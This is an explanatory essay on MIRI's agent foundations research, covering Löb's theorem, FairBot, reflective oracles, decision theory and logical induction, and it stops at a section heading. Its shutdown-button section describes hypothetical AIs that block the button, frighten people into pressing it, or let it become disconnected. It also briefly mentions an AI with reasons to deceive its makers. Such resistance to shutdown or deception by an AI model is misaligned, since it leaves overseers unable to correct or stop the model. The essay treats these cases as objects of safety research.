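# MIRI's agent foundations program as evidence on what talented theorists alone can achieve

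## What was the program, and why is it treated as evidence?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than humans. Between 2013 and 2024 it paid a small group of mathematicians and programmers to look for a mathematical theory of agents, which would explain what it is for a system to have goals, reason and make decisions. MIRI called this research agent foundations. The group hoped that such a theory would help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

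The researchers proved some admired theorems but did not solve alignment. People who argue about AI now cite that outcome as evidence of how far very able people can get on this kind of problem mainly by thinking about it. Some conclude that humanity should put off trying to solve alignment until it has smarter humans.

### From founding to closure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the organization with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose has changed several times since.

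- **2000:** The founders set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality with it.
- **Around 2003:** Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment, which it then called the "Friendly AI" problem.
- **About 2006 to 2012:** The institute mostly built communities, among them the rationalist community around the website LessWrong.
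- **2013:** It took its present name and made technical research its main work. Its first research agenda followed in 2014.
- **2017:** It began a new line of research that involved writing software, and in 2018 it decided to keep most of its results internal.
- **2023:** It moved its effort toward policy and public communication. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this the new top priority and gave growing pessimism about solving alignment in time as a reason.
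- **2024:** MIRI parted with the agent foundations team at the end of June. Its members, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, planned to continue as independent researchers.

MIRI's sustained research on agent foundations began only in 2013. The institute spent its first years trying to speed AI up and several later ones recruiting and building communities. Its theoretical work therefore covers a shorter period than its 2025 fundraising appeal suggests, which described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022.

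### Why theory came first

Textbook models of decision-making usually treat an agent as separate from its environment. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may have to reason about itself. MIRI calls the study of such systems embedded agency. Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI at the time, wrote in a strategy update that solutions to these problems would not directly show how to build a safe AI. The researchers wanted to clear up their own confusion about words like "alignment" so that later developers could see the problem clearly.

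MIRI called this aim deconfusion. Soares defined it as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and gave infinity as an example. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about it. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was a lesser mathematician than they were, because he had learned the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700. On this view, a few people do the hard conceptual work once, and everyone afterwards can learn the result from a book.

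Soares also used an example from physics. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electricity and magnetism, guided by intuitions he could not formalize. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and compressed it into a few lines of equations. Soares likened MIRI's unfinished thoughts to Faraday's journal. The comparison is slightly awkward because Faraday's journal recorded experiments, so Maxwell relied on someone else's laboratory work, while Cantor needed none.

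The work was urgent because AI developers can succeed without clear concepts. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding being involved. It selected for reproduction, but the humans it produced like ice cream and use birth control. Developers train modern AI systems in a loosely similar way, adjusting them step by step until they score well, and Soares feared that a system trained like this might come to pursue something that was merely correlated with a high score. Saying precisely how to prevent that would require exact notions of "optimization" and of "aiming" a system at a target, and he admitted he was confused about both. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat champions at chess and Go, reason only about a board, while a dangerous system would presumably reason about the world. But Soares could not say what the difference was. It could not simply be having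 accurate beliefs about the world, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the world with badly mistaken ideas of what was in it.

His beliefs about how such progress happens also shaped the group. He thought that some confusions can be resolved only after others, so the work has to proceed in sequence, and that the history of science shows small communities often make this kind of progress. He wrote that until the 2017 projects, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. So the group's small size was partly a choice. The group also had an unusual standard of success. Soares valued logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do that, and he said openly that working AI researchers had no use for it. Outsiders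 had few working demonstrations to go on, so they could judge such progress mostly by abstract argument.

Yudkowsky argued for theory in MIRI's fictional dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). It is set in a world where people have airplanes and speculate about spaceplanes, but have neither Newton's mechanics nor calculus. Alfonso, a skeptic, supposes that a pilot can point the nose at the Moon and steer along the way. Beth, who works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, a stand-in for MIRI, answers that nobody can yet plot any realistic path from the Earth to the Moon, and that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there.

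Beth's institute studies cannonballs. Its "tiling positions" problem is to find an angle and a speed at which an ideal cannon, on a perfectly round Earth without air, would send a ball around the planet again and again. Beth knows that no cannon will ever launch a spaceship. She argues that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find this problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. Solving it might bring her colleagues a little closer to being able to plan a landing. Another of their projects adds up ever smaller vectors, which the reader will recognize as calculus, though Alfonso cannot see what it has to do with rockets.

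Beth insists on mathematics because a simple, exact model lets one person show another that a design fails. A flowchart full of fins and steering gear is too vague to refute, so a field cannot build shared knowledge from designs like that. She wants to raise the chance of success from roughly zero to something above zero, though she promises no certainty.

The story explains the program's reasoning but cannot count as evidence for it, because every reader already knows that Newton's short theory exists. Nobody knows whether agency has a theory like that. Newton also had data, since he built on laws that Kepler drew from Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* moves the story back to 1400, when a would-be astronaut would have lacked the chemistry, materials science and precision engineering as well as the mathematics. It concludes that theoretical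 and engineering work on alignment are both reasonable. Beth herself concedes that it is hard to know in advance which questions are important.

### The inference under test

The argument from MIRI's record is roughly this. MIRI chose theorists for their unusual ability and their taste in foundational questions, and paid them to work on those questions full time. After ten years, they had made little progress on alignment. So equally able theorists working the same way should not expect to solve it, and perhaps nobody now alive should.

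This argument appears in a LessWrong thread on Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). Landau-Taylor complained that those who want to slow AI down never explain why a slower pace would lead to better decisions, except for Yudkowsky's plan to wait for breakthroughs in raising human intelligence. One participant in the thread had become pessimistic that even a hundred years of work would solve the open technical problems, and so had come to care far more about making humans smarter. To this participant, ten years of the best agent foundations work did not look like a clear tenth of what the problem needs, and a roughly hundredfold increase in the number of people working on "alignment" had mostly produced work that avoided the real difficulty. The participant put the chance of success at perhaps 25% if there were a century to build a field from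 scratch.

By early 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky both held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted it to pursue human cognitive enhancement, for instance by copying human minds onto computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that enhanced researchers would need only enough extra ability to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. But MIRI said it parted with its theorists because the two men had grown more pessimistic that the work would yield significant results in the time available, given how fast AI was advancing. That reason leaves open whether the theorists could have succeeded with more time.

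Each explanation for the program's shortfall suggests a different remedy. If the theorists lacked ability, there is a case for enhancing human intelligence, which tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, defends against the worry that it would also produce more brilliant people to build dangerous AI. If they lacked data, they needed engineers and working systems. If there were too few of them, money would have helped.

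Whether the program made "little headway" is open to dispute. A MIRI employee, speaking personally while answering questions about the organization's 2025 appeal, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a later research push had come to essentially nothing. The praise is a fair defense of the team's scholarship, but anyone who measures headway by whether alignment is solved can still say the program made little.

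### What "alone" could mean

In a claim about what theorists can achieve alone, "alone" can mean three things. It may mean without experiments, which describes MIRI well until 2017, but only partly afterward, when some of its staff wrote software to test their intuitions. It may mean without academia's referees, students and rival groups, which pure mathematicians rely on even though they don't run experiments either. Soares complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose only contribution was to make its readers a little less confused. Or it may mean without anyone even more talented to turn to.

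Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If the researchers mainly lacked colleagues and critics, their record is weak evidence about what pure theorists could do in a large university field. But a university post would not have solved their problem if they mainly lacked experiments.

### Three explanations and two confounds

The slow progress tells us something about what theorists can achieve if it was caused by hard problems, missing feedback or insufficient ability. Too little effort or a badly organized institution could have held back even excellent people working on tractable questions, so if either was the cause, the program is a poor test.

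If the problems are very hard for anyone, other strong groups that take up the same questions should get stuck in the same places, and comparable questions in logic should also have taken decades. A harsher version of this view is that agency has no compact theory to find. In the comments on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective of the alignment field, one reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any neat theory of it must rest on absurd simplifications. Another replied that people could have said the same of motion before Newton and of life before Darwin, and that a messy subject is hard to tell apart from one nobody has understood yet. The results offer some way to tell, because researchers should be able to drop their simplifying assumptions one at a time and keep most of what they proved if a theory exists, while the theorems should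 fail as soon as anyone drops an assumption if none does.

A lack of empirical feedback, meaning information from experiments or working systems that shows whether a theory describes anything real, would have different effects. The theorists would prove sound and even beautiful results, but nobody could connect them to a working system, and the group would struggle to tell which problem to take up next. Progress should then speed up once the same people start building things. The steam engine is the standard precedent, since engineers had it more than a century before physicists had thermodynamics. But a commenter on the same retrospective pointed out that science also helped the engineers, since James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat.

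If ability was the limit, one or two people should account for most of the deep results, and more researchers of ordinary talent should have added little. The most distinctive prediction is that a clearly more able newcomer, working on the same questions with no better data, should quickly solve problems that had stopped others for years. This explanation overlaps with the one from hard problems, because any problem is too hard for somebody. But some problems need an enormous number of hours from many competent people, while others need a person above some threshold of talent, and only the second kind supports the case for enhancing humans first. Some people expect both difficulties. A participant in the *Failed Strategy* thread guessed that the problem might need many hundreds of geniuses, and that no set of people alive today could solve it.

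Another participant in that thread objected that the experiment has hardly begun. They argued that rapid progress on deep problems usually takes a once-in-a-generation genius, a large body of researchers, or both, and MIRI had a very small team. If MIRI's results were limited because too few people worked on the problem, its output per researcher-year (one person's full-time research for a year) should be similar to that of other theoretical fields, and a group ten times the size should have produced several times as much. Soares's belief that deconfusion has to proceed in sequence counts against this explanation, because extra people can't do the later steps until someone has finished the earlier ones.

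The institution may also have been at fault. When Soares announced the policy of keeping results internal, he listed its drawbacks, including fewer chances to try out new researchers and less outside criticism. Wei Dai, commenting on *What Just Happened*, criticized MIRI's strategy of planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team. The retrospective's author thought this description overstated. If the institution was the obstacle, its former researchers should do better after leaving, and outsiders of similar talent should make progress on the same questions.

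A closed institution also weakens the evidence for every other explanation. *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* suggests that people hold back unusual ideas because they imagine MIRI has already tried them, failed, and never got around to writing it up. This is a guess about what other people suspect, and it doesn't prove that such failures exist. But an outsider who reads only what MIRI published cannot tell which problems its researchers tried and failed to solve and which they never attempted.

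## Which problems did it set, and what did it prove about them?

On 23 December 2014, MIRI released the agenda for its theoretical research. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described six topics they thought researchers could study before anyone knew how to build a machine smarter than humans. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper for each topic.

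MIRI considered program verification crucial but left it out because many people already worked on it. It also left out problems that people could safely hand over to a capable AI later. For example, an automated engineer could do useful research on computer vision even if its own vision were poor. But if a machine had reasons to deceive its makers, nobody could rely on it to work out how to remove those reasons.

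Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can finish that search, but it defines exactly what a practical chess program is meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein's results should therefore be judged by whether they specify the ideal correctly, not by whether anyone could run them on a real computer.

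The researchers gave this agenda their full attention for only about a year and a half. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which would take roughly half their time.

### The six problems

An AI system has to learn about a world that contains it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. But his predictor is outside the environment it predicts, and nobody had worked out the equivalent for an agent inside it. Such an agent also has to identify what its goals refer to in its model of the world. Suppose it is meant to produce diamond, which its makers defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If it later models the world with quantum physics, it must work out which parts of the new model are the atoms.

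The example for logical uncertainty is a box with a Rube Goldberg machine inside. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner might have the full blueprint but not enough time to work out the answer. MIRI's main response was logical induction.

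In decision theory, the agenda's example is an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using standard causal reasoning holds the copy's action fixed while comparing its own options, so it defects, even though the copy is certain to do the same as the agent. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of "logical counterfactuals", which would describe what else would be different if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give.

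A system that improves itself also has to judge successors more intelligent than it is. Existing verification methods could show that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they would help much less with an AI general running a whole war, because it would devise strategies that nobody had listed. If an agent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would be no smarter than the agent, so the agent must reason about a smarter successor in general terms. MIRI called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

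The last two topics concern human error. A corrigible system lets people correct it. For example, a corrigible AI with a shutdown button would try neither to block the button nor to press it. Value learning means learning from examples what people want. If the training examples label happy humans "good" and suffering humans "bad", the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things with smiles are good. A powerful system that learned this rule might build great numbers of smiling animatronic dolls.

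Most of the program's theorems up to 2017 concern agents that reason about themselves or each other. These topics are the part of the agenda closest to mathematical logic, where researchers already had strong tools.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains why the researchers modeled trust with formal proofs. The usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, cannot represent reasoning about a successor whose actions the agent cannot predict. A proof-based agent can reason about such a successor by proving general statements about it. MIRI thought real systems were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered proof-based agents the best formal model available.

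Let T be a system of axioms at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The notation □φ means "T proves φ", a statement that arithmetic can express by encoding proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "□φ implies φ", then T proves φ. So T cannot show that a proof of φ would be trustworthy unless it already proves φ.

A short argument in Halbach (2026), *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, shows that a system T is inconsistent if it proves, for every sentence φ, that □φ implies φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". Take a sentence γ that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove γ". Then T proves that □γ implies not-γ. By assumption, T also proves that □γ implies γ, so it proves not-□γ. Since T proves that not-□γ is equivalent to γ, it proves γ. But then T also proves □γ, which contradicts not-□γ.

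*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applied this to an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component of the agent suggests alternatives, each with a proof in T that it will do at least as well as the default. The agent follows a suggestion only if its proof is valid. The component could suggest a successor that works in exactly the same way.

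1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take its own default action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must go from "T proves this action is at least as good" to "this action is at least as good". If φ(a) stands for "action a is at least as good as the default", T must prove that □φ(a) implies φ(a), for every action a.
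3. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ(a) for every action a. In other words, T would prove that the successor could do nothing worse than its default, however destructive the action.

A sound system cannot prove this, so the agent gets stuck at step 2. It has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if the change is obviously harmless. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013.

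Simply letting the agent trust its successor leads to a different failure. Suppose an agent's only goal is that a certain button be pressed at some time. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. The goal is met either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox. A solution has to let the agent trust a successor enough to accept it, but not so much that the agent can put off its task forever.

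### The partial escapes

The simplest workaround uses a series of formal systems. The base system has the usual axioms of set theory, and each higher system adds the assumption that everything the system below it proves is true. An agent that uses the seventh system above the base can trust a successor that uses the sixth. But after seven rewrites the agent is using the base system and can't justify another rewrite.

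Herreshoff found an endless descending sequence of systems, which MIRI's researchers called a waterfall. Each system trusts the next on a condition that it can check for any particular number but cannot prove for all numbers at once. In the 2013 version, however, the systems prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. Herreshoff's agents also procrastinate. A later construction uses an endless sequence of systems that prove only true statements. Each trusts the next for a limited class of statements, including ones such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", for every t.

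Fallenstein's own proposal, model polymorphism, adds to the axioms a number k whose value the agent never learns. As long as k is above zero, the agent may trust its successor's proofs, but it must then replace k with k − 1. Someone outside the system can see that k could be arbitrarily large, so the agent can approve any number of rewrites. Since every chain of trust must end, the agent cannot put off its task forever. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later worked on implementing the idea in HOL, a program for checking proofs. MIRI noted that model polymorphism had passed peer review for a 2014 conference, in replies to reviewers published by the funder Open Philanthropy.

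Both of the original puzzles had technical solutions, but nobody at MIRI seems to have thought the matter settled. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, observes that the existing solutions handle every example considered so far, which makes their flaws harder to see. It proposes harder examples. In one, an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook, and reads it again a week later. It can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general conclude that the theorem is true. In another, an agent sees an exact copy of itself finish a hard decision, but can't save effort by making the same choice. In a third, an agent with a strict safety rule may want to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe tomorrow. Model polymorphism passes this last test, but Yudkowsky argued that it fails in spirit, because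 the agent trusts its future versions only because they are in the future.

It is unclear whether all this concerns AI or only formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that a system by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. But *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. So the danger of too much trust seems to carry over to a more realistic setting, but the Löbian obstacle, which took up most of the logical work, may not.

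In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the successor problem while working on something else. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Seven years later, the abstract of *Understanding Trust* described serious obstacles that Löb's theorem had posed for the proof-based work and mentioned no solution by Soares. His announcement shows that he believed he had a solution, but without a proof that others can check, it cannot count as part of what the program proved.

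### Two programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem also produced the program's neatest positive result. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it can never lose out to a defector. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the other defect.

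Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. FairBot instead looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true things, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

When FairBot meets FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection look equally possible. But let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates".

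1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" has a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies "A and B".
3. Löb's theorem applies to any statement of this form, so arithmetic proves "A and B".

The proofs the two programs are searching for therefore exist, and both programs cooperate. They cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects only when there isn't one. The same theorem that keeps an agent from trusting a successor lets two unrelated programs cooperate here. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and they can sometimes use axioms that contradict each other.

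FairBot's flaw is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates and that it could exploit at no risk. Barasz and colleagues defended exploiting such opponents with the example of a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" by not making its host sicker, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in a slightly stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

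No program can do best against every opponent, however, because for any program someone can write an opponent that punishes it and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker but still useful definition of an optimal program and didn't find one. They also stressed that the setting is artificial, since programs rarely exchange source code with perfect reliability and the proofs could take impractically long to find. They claimed only to have proved that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

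One of these restrictions could be removed. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed, and shows that they still cooperate. One would hope for such a result if there is a theory of agents to be found. But this is only one case, and it still assumes that the programs can read each other's code.

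Outsiders did some of the work behind this result, so dividing MIRI's results by the size of its payroll gives its staff too much credit. Vladimir Slepnev, who was not one of the paper's six authors, first proved that two FairBots cooperate, in an unpublished draft. The rest came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, more than a year before the agenda, and a National Science Foundation grant partly supported one participant's work on it.

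### Agents that predict each other

Provability works for programs that only need to establish one particular fact about each other. A general theory has to cover agents that form beliefs about everything around them, including other agents that are forming beliefs about them. With ordinary computation, this leads to a contradiction. If a program could always predict its own output, one could write a program that computes the prediction and then does the opposite.

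Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Theirs takes a number p and a program, which may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability that the program outputs 1 is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

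That freedom to answer at random removes the contradiction. A program might query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. Random answers are allowed in that case, so the oracle's answers are consistent with the program's behavior. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a single oracle exists that handles all such programs at once.

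An agent with such an oracle can treat other agents as ordinary parts of its environment. When several of these agents play a game, and each chooses the action that causes the best expected outcome, they arrive at a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This result derives players' behavior from a more general account of agents in a world, whereas game theorists had usually assumed that players are a special kind of object.

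Later work brought the oracle somewhat closer to what ordinary programs can compute. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used one to solve a long-standing problem in game theory: finding a rich set of strategies in which each player gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Their result also covers players who don't know which game they are in. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell from the guesses when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a fuller version of the same work, makes the proofs more rigorous and extends the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs.

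Reflective oracles come closer than anything else from this period, apart from logical induction, to what Shannon did for chess. They and FairBot each give a precise account of what agents do when they understand each other well, but the accounts disagree about the prisoner's dilemma, the program's favorite example. Two identical agents of the kind in *Reflective Oracles* would defect against each other, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played once, while two FairBots would cooperate.

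### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

The disagreement comes from an old dispute about what makes a decision good. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left.

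Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results, which is taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which is taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

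But evidential reasoning gives odd advice in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Evidential theory advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer.

Wei Dai had proposed a different approach, updateless decision theory, before the agenda appeared. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), one of the agenda's supporting papers, singles out two ideas from this line of work. An agent should choose a whole policy, with an action for each possible observation, and judge that policy from the standpoint the agent had before observing anything. It should also take into account that other systems may be running or predicting the same reasoning.

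Parfit's hitchhiker shows why the choice of policy matters. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if the driver can tell that they will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, so a follower of causal or evidential decision theory would keep the money. A driver who reads people well will therefore leave followers of either theory in the desert, but will rescue a hitchhiker who adopts a policy of paying and sticks to it.

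*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) builds a theory around the second idea. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect computed the same function, so the box is full if the function outputs "one box." In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't depend on the function, so the agent may smoke. The hitchhiker pays because the driver's prediction depends on the same function as the payment. An agent playing against its exact copy cooperates.

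The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that functional decision theory sometimes tells people to do things that are plainly bad for them. Suppose that having children would make a man miserable, and that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so the theory tells him to have children. But he already exists, and his choice can't affect his father's. Defenders reply that the man is assumed to prefer a miserable life to none, and that people who follow the theory are more likely to get that life.

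William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar objection in 2019 with a starker case. Someone must take one of two boxes. The left box visibly contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it, and the right box costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would take the right box. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box. MacAskill thought that a person who knows for certain what each action will lead to should choose the one with the better outcome.

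The defenders answer that an agent disposed to take the left box will almost never find a bomb in it, and so will almost always save $100. That is true, but it concerns which disposition is best to have before the predictor acts, while MacAskill was asking what to do once the agent can see the bomb. No calculation settles which question a theory of rational choice should answer. The defenders' question may matter more to someone designing an AI system, since the designer does choose a disposition in advance, but this doesn't make the theory correct for an agent already looking at the bomb.

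MacAskill's other objection is harder to answer. Functional decision theory depends on whether two physical systems compute the same function, and he argued that this often has no definite answer because it depends on how one interprets their symbols. Soares and Fallenstein had raised a similar difficulty in the agenda. They asked what counts as a copy if the other agent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the first agent's behavior only 98% of the time. Defenders can say that a good predictor must be tracking something about the agent. That may be enough for Newcomb's problem, where the connection is stipulated. An AI system would have to find such connections for itself, which would require the theory of logical counterfactuals that the agenda had listed as an open problem.

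### The shutdown button

In their 2015 paper on corrigibility, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky took on a deliberately small problem. They tried to design a preference that would make an AI pursue an ordinary goal until someone pressed a button, and then shut down. They wanted the AI to do its job well until then and to have no reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted any new machines it built to obey the button.

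The obvious approach, giving the AI one score for doing its job and another for shutting down after a button press, can give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If it expects 100 points for continuing to work and 10 for shutting down after a press, it will try to keep people away from the button. If its makers raise the shutdown score to 150, it will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

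Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adds a correction that makes the two outcomes exactly equal. In this example the AI would get 90 extra points after a press, and its makers would recalculate the bonus for every action it considers. The AI then gains nothing by influencing the button, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. In effect it plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so if keeping it connected takes even a little effort away from the AI's job, the AI will let it become disconnected. It will also leave the shutdown mechanism out of any helpers it builds if that takes slightly less effort.

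The agenda had already called utility indifference a partial solution. The 2015 paper examined several variations, found none that met all the requirements, and left the problem open. An engineer could recognize a solution to this problem more easily than to any of the other five, because the required behavior is specific and anyone can describe it. The researchers could say precisely how each proposal fails, the kind of progress Beth defends in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, but they could not write down a preference that works, even for an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power.

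## What does logical induction achieve, and how was it found?

Logical induction, the program's best-known result, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computing time. MIRI released it in September 2016.

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe someone who is unsure about arithmetic. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so in the logician's sense "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A statement can never be less probable than one that implies it, so a perfect reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit, without having calculated anything. Statisticians have known about this difficulty since at least 1950.

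In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues listed seventeen proposed requirements for good reasoning about logic. They designed their method to meet only two: a computer must be able to carry it out, and nobody with limited computing time should be able to exploit it by betting against it. They then proved that ten of the others follow. This is good evidence that the definition captures something real about reasoning, although several of the ten hold only in the very long run.

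### Prices, proofs and traders

The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% probability on that day and will buy or sell shares at that price.

A program called the deductive process outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before they appear on the list.

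The traders are also programs, and each day a trader outputs a strategy that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. The criterion covers only efficiently computable traders, whose running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. The amount a trader buys or sells must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change cannot switch it from buying heavily to selling heavily.

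To judge a trader's success, one values its holdings under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. Let Tᵢ be its trades on day i, including the cash it pays or receives. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be what it has gained or lost by day n if W is the correct assignment. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with the theorems published by day n }

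has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, it risks a limited loss for unlimited gains. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

If a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. The trader risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and after that it gains 50 cents a day without end.

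A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the trader's shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment. The market therefore has to price related sentences consistently even when no proof will ever settle which of them are true.

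The criterion relaxes the standard set by an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities should not allow a bookmaker to sell them a set of bets that is sure to lose, known as a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem the person doesn't can always do this, so avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against bookmakers who must work out their bets in a reasonable time.

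### How the algorithm sets its prices

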